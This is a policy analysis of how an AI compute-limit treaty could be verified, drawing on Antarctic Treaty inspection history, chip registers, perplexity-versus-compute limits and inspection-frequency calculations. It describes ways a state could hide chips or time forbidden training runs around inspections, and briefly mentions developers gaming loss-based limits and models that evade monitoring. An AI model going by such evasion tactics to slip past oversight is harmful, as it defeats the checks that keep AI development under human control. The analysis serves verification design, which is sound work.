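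The draft limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training to 10²³ FLOP. The post-training limit is mainly meant to stop developers from substantially improving existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the training limit, and developers have published the weights of many of them, which no agreement could recall.

Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP. Before a larger training run starts, the state must report it to the agreement's technical body, estimate how much compute it will use, and give the body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.

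A limit stated in FLOP also needs rules for counting operations. AI chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Sixteen H100s at half their capacity would therefore take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 8-bit numbers, instead of four years with 16-bit numbers. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their count by using shorter numbers.

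Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do. They chose to limit training compute instead because developers can calculate it in advance, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The weakness of this choice is that a fixed amount of compute can produce a more capable model every year. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, but this restriction would be much harder to verify than a count of chips. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The United States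 and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could restore the old thresholds by blocking approval.

### Registering the chips

Inspectors can't count operations from outside a building, so the draft's declarations start with hardware. They cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Without the last two conditions, an owner could avoid the rule by putting 16 chips in each of a hundred rooms.

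Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of these groups, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, it would have to give 14 days' notice and receive approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that a state could not write off chips and then use them elsewhere. The technical body would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility.

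Like Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, this requires an initial account followed by advance notice, but here the declaration is also a request for permission, which a state must file before it moves its chips or starts a large training run. That should prevent the careless reporting that has spoiled the Antarctic record, but it will not make a state declare chips it means to hide.

To find hidden chips, the other parties need evidence from sources other than the declaring state. Scher and colleagues rate several such sources by the size of the group of chips. The times in the table assume 8-bit arithmetic at half capacity.

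| Chips in the group (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
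| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

The 1,000-chip row in the table is worrying because a group of that size could finish seven prohibited runs between two updates of the register and is too small to spot reliably from above. Inspectors can use the register to identify which buildings need continuous monitoring, but it can't detect a run by itself.

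The draft's 120-day deadline for a complete register is also optimistic, since its own timetable allows two years to find chips in groups of between 16 and 100. An honest government would probably submit an incomplete register and keep correcting it. Its rival would then have to distinguish those corrections from disclosures by a government that had hidden chips and feared discovery.

### OpenAI's alternative

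In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting something closer to ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published the company's scores, though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Testers run it on text from outside its training data and note the probability, p, that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Over N pieces, they calculate:

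loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave the correct piece a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set the minimum perplexity a model may have.

Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Rival governments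 would need to settle all of this before signing an agreement.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the compute falls but the perplexity score still reflects the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a personal comment from a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who for this reason called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute". Developers can also follow the score during training and stop before they reach a limit, which partly answers the worry that abilities are unpredictable.

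Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss covers only pre-training, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for solving problems. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

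OpenAI's scores support this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit that barely allowed GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pre-training has improved sharply since then, so perplexity may be a better guide to the newest models than it was to those earlier ones.

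Kaplan also thinks that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

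In an agreement between rivals, the decisive objection to a limit on test scores is that developers could game it. Developers normally want good scores, and testers know how to look for the tricks that inflate them. A limit would reward bad scores, and it is hard to prove that a model could have done better. Scores are also hard to compare, because developers divide text into pieces differently. If two models predict a text equally well but one uses pieces twice as long, it will have a perplexity of 16 when the other has 4. Testers could fix this by scoring each character, but differences in training data would remain. An inspector who didn't trust the developer's figure would also have to run the model, which its owner wants to protect.

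A limit on compute avoids some of these problems. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, so its thresholds apply to the stage that perplexity misses, but they do not count the compute a finished model uses to answer. Cheating on a compute limit also requires physical chips, which somebody had to make and deliver. Compute is therefore the better basis for the legal limit, and tests of ability are more useful for deciding when to change it. The draft has the technical body evaluate models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and adjust the thresholds if those models are more capable than expected.

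Kaplan would track several measures together, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how far AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some related ones, such as how a company divides its compute between different uses. Rivals could use the breakdown of compute because they could compare it with the number of chips on the register. The other measures depend on a company's internal records, and a foreign government would have little reason to believe them without the kind of access Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators.

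### What States A and B declare

In the invented case, A and B each have 40 data centres and a shared limit on training runs. Each state should declare every data centre's address and owner, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, how the chips are connected, and how much electricity the site can draw. Each state should also give notice of planned training runs above a threshold set below the limit. Since a run can span several sites, each notice has to cover the whole run and name every data centre involved.

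Suppose B declares 2 million chips, all equivalent to H100s, or an average of 50,000 per data centre. A can check this against manufacturers' sales records, which show that buyers in B have received 2.15 million chips. B has certificates for the destruction of 60,000, which leaves 90,000 unaccounted for.

On the assumptions in the table, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Even if B's declaration were 99% accurate, the missing 1% would be 20,000 chips, which could reach that limit in 14 hours. An audit of a whole country's sales is unlikely to be much more accurate than that. If A and B instead set their limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 20,000 chips would need 58 days, and at 10²⁷ FLOP about 19 months. A higher limit is much easier to verify, because a cheat has to hide more chips or hide them for longer, but it also permits more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues set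 theirs low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. As a result, their agreement requires finding very small numbers of chips.

How far A can trust sales records depends on who keeps them. If B makes its own chips, A would be checking B's declaration against the records of B's own companies. Records from a third country are more convincing, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Official sales figures for China would also leave out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

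Electricity use provides a separate check. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs about 35 megawatts for the chips alone, and more for cooling and other equipment. If one of B's sites draws far more than its declared chips could use, A should ask what else is in the building. If it draws much less, the chips may be idle, or B may have moved some of them.

The missing 90,000 chips would need 63 megawatts. In a single building they would require large power lines that a satellite could see. B might disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter. But B could spread the chips over 90 sites of 1,000, each drawing 0.7 megawatts, and then satellites and power data wouldn't help much. A would have to rely on sales records and on people willing to talk, such as technicians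 who had installed the equipment.

A missing entry in B's register is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that B has cheated. The chips might be in a warehouse or on a lorry, or belong to a university that didn't know about the agreement. The size of the gap matters, and so does whether B reported it before A found it. A and B can make gaps easier to interpret by requiring an entry in every field, even if it is zero. In the EIES, a blank under military personnel could mean that there were none or that nobody filled in the form. If B had declared forty data centres and had to write "none" for any others, and A then found a forty-first, B could not say that it had forgotten to answer.

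## Carrying out inspections: who goes, what they do and how often

After A and B exchange their lists of data centres, each has to send people to check the other's list against the actual buildings. Governments have inspected Antarctic stations this way since 1963. Their teams have had little trouble getting into stations once they arrived, but reaching them is harder, and many stations go decades without a visit.

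### The first inspections, 1963 and 1964

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at McMurdo and South Pole, two stations run by its ally the United States. In 1964 American observers visited several foreign facilities, including two Soviet ones. Their instructions from Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, quoted by CSIS, were to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been "both friendly and cooperative". Officials in Washington did not want surprise visits to spoil the existing goodwill. With later arms talks in mind, they also hoped to show the Soviet Union that inspectors need not be hostile. Afterwards the United States published its findings instead of classifying them.

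An Antarctic inspection has never implied an accusation. The Americans didn't have to suspect the Soviet Union of anything before visiting a Soviet station, and Soviet staff had no reason to take the visit as an insult. Designers of an AI agreement could aim for this by starting visits in the first month, at sites that nobody suspects, and among allies as well as rivals. If the first visit came only after an intelligence report, every later one would look like an accusation of cheating.

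### Naming the team and getting it there

A government that plans an inspection first tells the other parties who its observers are, so hosts know who might come but not where or when. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties its observers' names and agencies, but no destinations or goals. Australia named its team of four on 20 December, sixteen days before its first visit.

An AI agreement would need more than this, because Antarctica has no border officials. A host state could delay an inspection by taking three weeks to issue a visa. Each state would have to approve a pool of the other's inspectors in advance and issue them visas that stay valid even if unused.

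The Australian team consisted of the director of the country's Antarctic agency, a lawyer from the foreign ministry, a policy adviser and a field leader, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). The American team that season included national security experts from the State Department and the Coast Guard, as well as specialists in polar operations and the environment. Any of them could collect information on any subject.

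The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists what nine governments and an environmental coalition looked for in an inspection team. They wanted people who knew treaty law and could judge the condition of fuel tanks and sewage systems. They also mentioned first aid, photography and the care of historic huts. Nobody seems to have asked for expertise in weapons, radio equipment or military organisation.

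The list reflects a change in what inspectors do. Since 1998, when the treaty's environmental protocol came into force, they have checked compliance with environmental rules as well as the ban on military activity. A team chosen from the 2017 list would be good at finding a leaking fuel drum but probably less good at working out what an antenna is for. AI inspection teams could lack technical skills in the same way if governments filled them with lawyers and building-safety officers. Each team needs someone who can read a network diagram and question the engineer who drew it.

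### Short notice

In 2020, the American inspection team notified its three chosen stations about 36 hours before reaching the first, South Korea's Jang Bogo. The treaty does not require notice, but CSIS explains that it reduces disruption to the station's work and the risk of a transport emergency. Press and McGee (2026) point out in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* that most inspected sites get some notice for the same safety reasons. In the 2017 discussion, the United States insisted on keeping the option to arrive without notice.

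As a result, officials use the word "unannounced" loosely. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) counts fifteen "unannounced inspections" by the United States, including the one in 2020.

In Antarctica, 36 hours' notice does little harm because nobody can dismantle a runway in that time, but it would ruin a data centre inspection. Ten thousand H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so an operator could start a forbidden run after receiving notice and finish it before inspectors arrived. If the limit were higher and a forbidden run took longer, the operator could save the half-trained model, switch to permitted work and resume after the visit. Notice for a data centre would have to be an hour or two, or inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips were doing before the visit.

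### Borrowed transport

Australia's 2020 inspection trip covered six stations. The team flew from New Zealand to McMurdo on an American aircraft, under an arrangement for sharing transport between Australia and the United States. Another American plane took them to an Italian airstrip. Italy housed them and lent them helicopters, which they used around the Korean, Chinese and German sites. They then joined an Australian aircraft, which took them to a second Chinese site and to Molodezhnaya, an old Russian station. Bad weather helped keep them there from 25 January to 2 February. They left Antarctica on 27 February, eight weeks after they arrived.

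At Molodezhnaya the Russians housed the team and drove it to and from the airstrip, and Belarus supplied the snow vehicles that carried the observers to its own station nearby. This help gave the inspected states control over part of the journey. CSIS recommends that the United States use its own transport, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* notes that a research ship can help with this. Many governments own neither ships nor aircraft that can reach most of the continent. France named this as an obstacle in 2017, along with the difficulty of finding experts who could spare the time.

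Data centres are far easier to reach than Antarctic stations. A commercial flight and a hired car would often be enough, so the low frequency of Antarctic visits is a poor guide to how often AI inspectors could go.

### What inspectors do at a station

The Australians inspected Jang Bogo on the morning of 5 January 2020 and the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island that afternoon. At Jang Bogo, the station leader gave a presentation, then he and technical staff walked round with the inspectors. The inspectors saw the control room, laboratories, kitchen, medical suite, generators, workshops and fuel stores, and compared the buildings with the environmental evaluation that South Korea had published before construction. Staff answered every question and let the inspectors into every area they asked to see.

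The 2017 paper recommends that at least one inspector speak the staff's language or that the team bring a translator. A shared language would matter even more in a data centre, where the useful evidence may be a comment in the code or a technician's offhand remark.

Most teams also carry a checklist. The Consultative Parties adopted the current checklists in 2010 as an aid, and several governments stress that they must not restrict what an inspector may look at. The checklists cover much more than military matters, including subjects such as telecommunications and medical facilities. Argentina and France fill them in for their own stations before anyone visits, which saves time during the inspection. Norway had doubts about completing too much in advance, because what a team finds at the station is the most interesting part.

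Both sides of that disagreement have a point, and an AI agreement could satisfy both. The operator would complete one copy of the form beforehand, and the inspectors would fill in a blank copy as they walked round, because if they started from the operator's answers they would tend to see what they expected to see. The inspectors would treat any difference between the two copies as a finding.

A form should also separate what inspectors saw from what someone told them. The Australian report on Jang Bogo, in a passage that draws on staff accounts, states that the station used no military personnel. An American team that visited in the same summer found military personnel there. The personnel may have arrived between the two visits, or the Koreans may have understood the question differently. South Korea broke no rule in either case, since the treaty allows soldiers to support research. But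 two competent teams recorded opposite answers on one of the things Antarctic inspectors most need to know.

Half a day is a short time to inspect a building with 50,000 chips, the average for B's data centres. Inspectors could check a random sample of the serial numbers on B's register rather than all of them. If 1% of the entries were false, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So one morning might be enough to test the register, though the checks would not show what the chips had been computing.

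### Publishing the report

Under the environmental protocol, the inspecting government sends its report to the states whose stations it inspected and lets them comment. The report and comments then go to all the parties, which discuss them at their next annual meeting, and the report then becomes public. The Australian report has a section on comments for each station. The Australian team found every facility in compliance with the treaty, although the decaying buildings and waste at Molodezhnaya worried them. The American team of 2020 found no violations of the rules on peaceful use, and the United States published its report.

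Publishing inspection reports allows small states that can't afford their own inspections to benefit from those of other states. AI inspectors could not publish as freely, because a detailed account of a data centre would help competitors and saboteurs. They could publish their conclusion and the number of sites visited, and give the details only to the parties to the agreement.

### The American inspection of January 2026

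In January 2026 an American team inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the coast of East Antarctica. It was the first American inspection in six years, and the State Department announced it on 22 January, after the team had finished. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) calls it a surprise inspection, but the stations may still have had a day or two of notice, given how officials use such words.

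The trip lasted five days and included people from the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point. China Decoded, a newsletter, lists Zhongshan, China's station in the hills, among the sites the Americans visited. The institute cites a former White House official who said Washington was worried that Chinese stations might serve military as well as civilian purposes. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy replied that China's activities were consistent with the treaty.

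The area was also a sensible choice because it includes Progress, a year-round Russian station in the Larsemann Hills. Progress opened in 1989, yet the 2017 paper's table of neglected sites shows no inspection of it. Australian officials went there in January 2020 but recorded the trip as an official visit, not an inspection.

The United States submitted its report to the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May, where the parties "welcomed" it, according to the communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The communiqué contains none of the findings, and diplomats can welcome almost any report. The State Department's January announcement, as Muntean quotes it, covered the aims of the inspection, such as checking compliance with the bans on military activity and mining. Neither document contains an accusation against any of the four states or a finding that they complied.

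Muntean argues that the American inspection record shows that the treaty provides "significant oversight and deterrence benefits". The record certainly shows oversight, but deterrence is harder to establish because nobody knows what other states would have built without the American inspections.

### Who inspects, and which stations they miss

The treaty's secretariat counts 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, or about one a year. Each inspection is a whole trip, which may cover several stations. Twelve countries took part in the first three decades and 22 in the next three, so the Cold War powers are no longer the only ones carrying out inspections.

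The United States has made the most inspection trips, although sources disagree about how many. HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* reported that the 2020 inspection was the fifteenth by the American government's count, which makes the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth. A CSIS article by Muntean, who led the 2020 inspection, puts the total at 17 by 2020, but his 2026 piece uses the government's count, which is the better one to cite. Britain has made eight trips but has inspected 138 sites, the most of any country.

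Russia and China make little use of their right to inspect. China inspected in 1990 and 2015. CSIS mentions only two Russian inspections, both carried out jointly with the United States in 2012, and suggests that the Soviet Union's general hostility to inspection made it reluctant to inspect others. A government that never sends observers gets no reassurance from the treaty, and may come to see inspection as something that other countries do to it. A and B could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum as well as a maximum number of visits for each side to make.

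States with territorial claims tend to inspect the areas they claim. All six of Argentina's trips and all six of Chile's were to areas they claim, as were six of Britain's eight. These states can reach their own areas most easily by ship and aircraft, and they like to know what foreigners are doing there. Australia is the main exception. The United States has no claim, and in 2020 it sent its team to New Zealand's claimed area without telling New Zealand, which showed that a claim cannot obstruct an inspection.

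Nobody coordinates the inspections, so coverage is uneven. Australian and American teams both inspected Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island in the summer of 2020. In the table from 2017, Argentina's Belgrano II had not been inspected since 1982, and France's Dumont d'Urville and Russia's Mirny had not been inspected since 1994, though all three operate all year. Kunlun, a Chinese station that opened in 2009, had never been inspected. Many of the other sites in the table are small summer camps, and Australia argued reasonably that inspectors with limited money should concentrate on large stations.

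Molodezhnaya went 37 years without an inspection on the ground, although Australia observed it from the air in 2010 (Australian Antarctic Program, *Treaty inspections*). Press and McGee would like more aerial inspection, using newer technology, because it could reach remote stations and would suit countries with few ships and planes. Aerial inspection would help less with AI, because an aircraft can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment but not what is under the roof.

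Inspectors also keep to the summer, when ships and aircraft can move. The inspections of 2012, 2020 and 2026 all took place between December and February. Anyone carrying out a forbidden activity at a station in June could be fairly confident that no inspectors would arrive.

### The chance of a visit

Let λ be the average number of visits that a site receives in a year, and suppose the visits come at random. Divide a violation lasting T years into n short periods. The chance of a visit in any one of them is about λT/n, so the chance of no visit in the whole time is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). Therefore:

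chance of at least one visit during the violation = 1 − exp(−λT)

Suppose that Antarctica has 75 stations and that inspectors make one trip a year, visiting five of them. This is roughly the pace of the past six decades, although British trips have averaged 17 sites. Then λ is 5/75 a year, so each station is visited once every fifteen years on average. A secret military base that operated for ten years would have a 49% chance of being visited in that time. A violation that lasted three months, as a large training run might, would have a 1.7% chance of a visit while it was under way.

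Doubling the number of visits raises these figures to 74% and 3.3%. The real chance of reaching a short violation is lower if the violator can choose the season, because visits are not random and hardly any take place in winter. Antarctic inspectors therefore have a fair chance of reaching something large and permanent, like a base, but almost no chance of reaching anything brief.

Suppose B inspects A's 40 data centres and wants a 90% chance of visiting the site of a three-month violation before it ends. Then exp(−λ × 0.25) must equal 0.1, so λ must be 9.2 visits per site per year. That is about 370 visits a year across all 40 sites, or one to each site every 40 days on average.

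Random inspections require 210 more visits a year than a fixed timetable, but they stop A from predicting when B will come. If B instead visited every data centre exactly once every three months, it would need only 160 visits a year and could not miss a three-month run, but A would know the dates and could pause the run for the day. With random visits, an inspection yesterday does not change the chance of another tomorrow.

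Assuming a three-month run also makes the inspectors' task easier. On the earlier assumptions, 50,000 chips running for that long would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips would pass it in under six hours. Even for a run lasting a whole day, B would need to visit every site more than twice a day, so it would do better to station inspectors at each site.

### Logs, and visits that find nothing

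B can reduce the number of visits by making the evidence last longer than the violation. Suppose A's chips record their workloads and A has to keep the records for a year. A visit during the run or in the year after it could then reveal the run, so T becomes fifteen months instead of three. The number of visits needed falls from 370 to 74, or to 18 if A has to keep the records for five years. Antarctic inspectors get the same benefit without planning for it, because runways and fuel depots last for years.

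The saving depends on A being unable to alter the logs. If A's engineers can delete an entry, T goes back to three months and B may not realise it. If instruments inside the data centre reported to B continuously, B would not need visits to catch the run. Inspectors would then go mainly to check the instruments for tampering and to investigate strange readings.

A visit might also miss the violation. An inspector might walk past the machines involved and see only racks of working chips, as in any data centre. Let q be the chance that a visit during the violation, or while the evidence survives, reveals it. If q is the same for each visit and the visits are independent, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−qλT). When q is one half, B needs twice as many visits for the same chance of detection as when q is one.

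| How long the evidence lasts | Visits a year for a 90% chance, if every visit detects | Visits a year, if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 33,600 | 67,200 |
| Three months | 370 | 740 |
| Three months, plus logs kept for one year | 74 | 147 |
| Three months, plus logs kept for five years | 18 | 35 |
| Ten years | 9 | 18 |

If each visit has almost no chance of detecting a violation, even many visits are unlikely to find one. Inspectors' ability to tell a forbidden workload from a permitted one therefore matters more than the number of inspectors. Assuming that visits are independent is also optimistic, because a disguise that fools the first team will probably fool the second.

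The formula also assumes that B chooses sites at random, but a sensible inspector would target them. In 2020 US inspectors went to the Ross Sea partly because three countries had been building there since the last US visit. B could watch for unexplained jumps in electricity use and inspect those data centres first. If that reliably narrowed the search to four sites, 37 visits a year would be as effective as 370 random ones. A would try to keep its power use steady, though, and λ would still be zero for any data centre that B doesn't know about.

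A could also spread a run across several sites. If it used ten, 37 visits a year would give B a 90% chance of reaching at least one. But each site would hold only a tenth of the evidence, so q would probably fall as the required λ became easier to meet.

### National teams

The remaining decision is who employs the inspectors. In Antarctica they work for individual governments, as the United States wanted after its experience in Korea. A national team can go when its government decides, but its report is only one government's opinion, as Argentina remarked in the 2017 discussion. A state that dislikes the findings can dismiss them as politically motivated.

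For AI, the larger problem is that inspectors might pass secrets to their own governments. An American observer in a Chinese data centre would be working for a government whose companies compete with the centre's owner, so China would suspect spying, perhaps rightly. Strict limits on what observers may see would reduce this risk but also lower q.

### Joint teams

In January 2012 Russia and the United States inspected Antarctic stations together for the first time. The U.S. State Department (2012) announced that it would lead the six-day inspection jointly with the Russian foreign ministry, with support from both countries' polar programmes. The two countries carried out another joint inspection that December. Relations between them were unusually good at the time. Governments that have taken part in joint inspections mostly speak well of them. The partners can share costs and language skills,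 and their findings look less partisan. Australia warned that joint trips are harder to plan, and Germany thought that no more than three countries should take part.

But the Americans and Russians inspected other countries' stations rather than each other's. In 2012 they visited the Chinese and Indian stations in the Larsemann Hills. The 2017 table shows no inspection of Progress, the Russian station in the same hills. The exercise helped the two governments cooperate, but neither learned anything from it about the other's stations.

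CSIS suggests that the United States and China might now try a joint Antarctic inspection to show commitment to the treaty. The inspection would give officials who may one day have to inspect each other low-risk practice in working together, but it should not count as verification of either country.

A and B could instead use mixed teams to inspect their data centres. Half of each team would then work for the host, which is acceptable only if the other half can write its own report. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a large training run before it starts. Joint teams suit this task because either side can stop the run by refusing. But if both sides had to agree before reporting a violation, the side that cheated could block the report.

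### A standing inspectorate

Other treaties rely on an international staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about a hundred inspectors. These figures come from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026. The paper uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

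In the treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as the two-state treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage mutual inspections but hundreds can't easily coordinate them, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, with the OPCW as a model.

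The data support a weaker conclusion, because they show how often governments chose each arrangement, not how well it worked. Even among the larger treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms did not use an international body. An agreement that consisted mainly of promises between the United States and China would resemble the two-party treaties, in which the parties nearly always carried out the inspections themselves.

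Their finding on remote monitoring is more useful. International inspectorates used it eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals in place between visits. AI verification would depend on such equipment because a short training run would require so many visits. A permanent organisation is better suited to installing the equipment, maintaining it and reading its output for years than a team a government assembles every few summers.

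Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that the clauses protecting national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools such as satellites, all came from two-party treaties. This was true of all ten clauses against interfering with these tools and all seven bans on concealment. A and B should copy both kinds of clause even if they set up an inspectorate, because each will still watch the other's data centres from above.

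The proposed international inspectorate would respond automatically to unusual computing activity, without waiting for a member state to complain. Its proponents argue that governments have not demanded special inspections when a great power backed the suspected state. In an AI agreement, the suspected state might itself be a great power. Automatic triggers would help if the parties could agree in advance on what counts as unusual, but each party would then know exactly how much it could do without triggering an inspection. Random visits from the first month would be a useful addition because they require neither a complaint nor a trigger.

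The Antarctic environmental protocol lets the parties' annual meeting appoint its own observers, under procedures that the meeting would have to establish. By 2017 it had never done so. France thought that appointing them might help direct inspections to the right places. Since the parties decide by consensus, any Consultative Party could block the procedures, so rivals who wanted a standing inspectorate for an AI agreement would have to write the rules before signing.

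The best arrangement for two rivals is probably a permanent technical staff to look after the monitoring equipment, combined with a right for each government to send its own inspectors to any declared site. Those visits could continue even if the permanent staff became deadlocked, as the Korean commission did.

### Finding the staff

Visits need not require many inspectors. If a team of four spends three working days on each visit, including travel and writing up, 370 visits a year would take about 1,100 team-days. Five teams, or 20 people, could manage that. Stationing inspectors permanently at each site would take many more. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Posting thirty people at each of 40 data centres would take 1,200 inspectors.

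Pay is the obvious difficulty in recruiting and keeping AI inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it already loses experienced people.

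Twenty inspectors at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which is small for a government and far less than the hundreds of millions it costs to build a single leading model. International organisations would struggle to pay a few specialists eight times as much as their colleagues, but A and B could set up a separate pay scale.

Even with higher pay, inspectors might later work for a developer at home, which would pay for what they had learned in three years inside a rival's data centres. Inspectors whose careers end after seven years would almost certainly have to look for another job. A long ban on working for developers would reduce the risk but make recruiting harder. Inspectors would also need regular retraining, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspectors' procedures of 1997 still largely work. The Antarctic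 checklists were only seven years old when Germany and South Africa asked in 2017 whether they needed revising.

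## Telling permitted from forbidden use of the same equipment

Inspectors can see equipment, but the rules they check are often about how people use it. Observers in Antarctica have had the right to look at everything since 1961, yet governments still argue about what some of the equipment there is for. Data centres are a harder case, because the same chips can run a permitted workload and, an hour later, a forbidden one, with no visible change in the hall.

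### Soldiers and satellite dishes in Antarctica

The easiest case is military personnel, whom the treaty allows if they support research. Several governments depend on them: the New York Air National Guard flies much of the American programme's inland cargo in ski-equipped aircraft, and the armed forces of Argentina and Chile run stations. An inspector can count the soldiers, ask what each one does and look for weapons. These checks address most of the concern, since a base that could threaten anyone would need far more than a few mechanics and pilots. But they don't cover what the soldiers learn, and a pilot who spends a season landing on ice gains experience that would be useful in an Arctic war.

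Permitted and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart in satellite navigation. Systems such as the American GPS and the Chinese BeiDou use reference stations, which are receivers at precisely known positions. Operators compare a receiver's true position with the one the satellites give it, and use the difference to correct the system. The same corrections can help a glaciologist measure how fast ice is moving or an army aim missiles.

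An American report cited by the Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, lists four Chinese stations that can serve as BeiDou reference stations. China has been fairly open about this. Wu Xuefeng, who led a BeiDou project in Antarctica, said the project would make the system more precise, according to GPS World. In the same story, Bård Wormdal, a Norwegian author, said the Chinese military wants BeiDou for guiding missiles, while China maintains that its Antarctic work is peaceful. An inspector could identify the receiver and the satellites it tracks, but the corrections leave the station as ordinary data that anyone in Beijing might use.

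The military value of these stations may also be shrinking. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that BeiDou's accuracy in the southern hemisphere depends less on Antarctica now that China has stations in Africa and South America.

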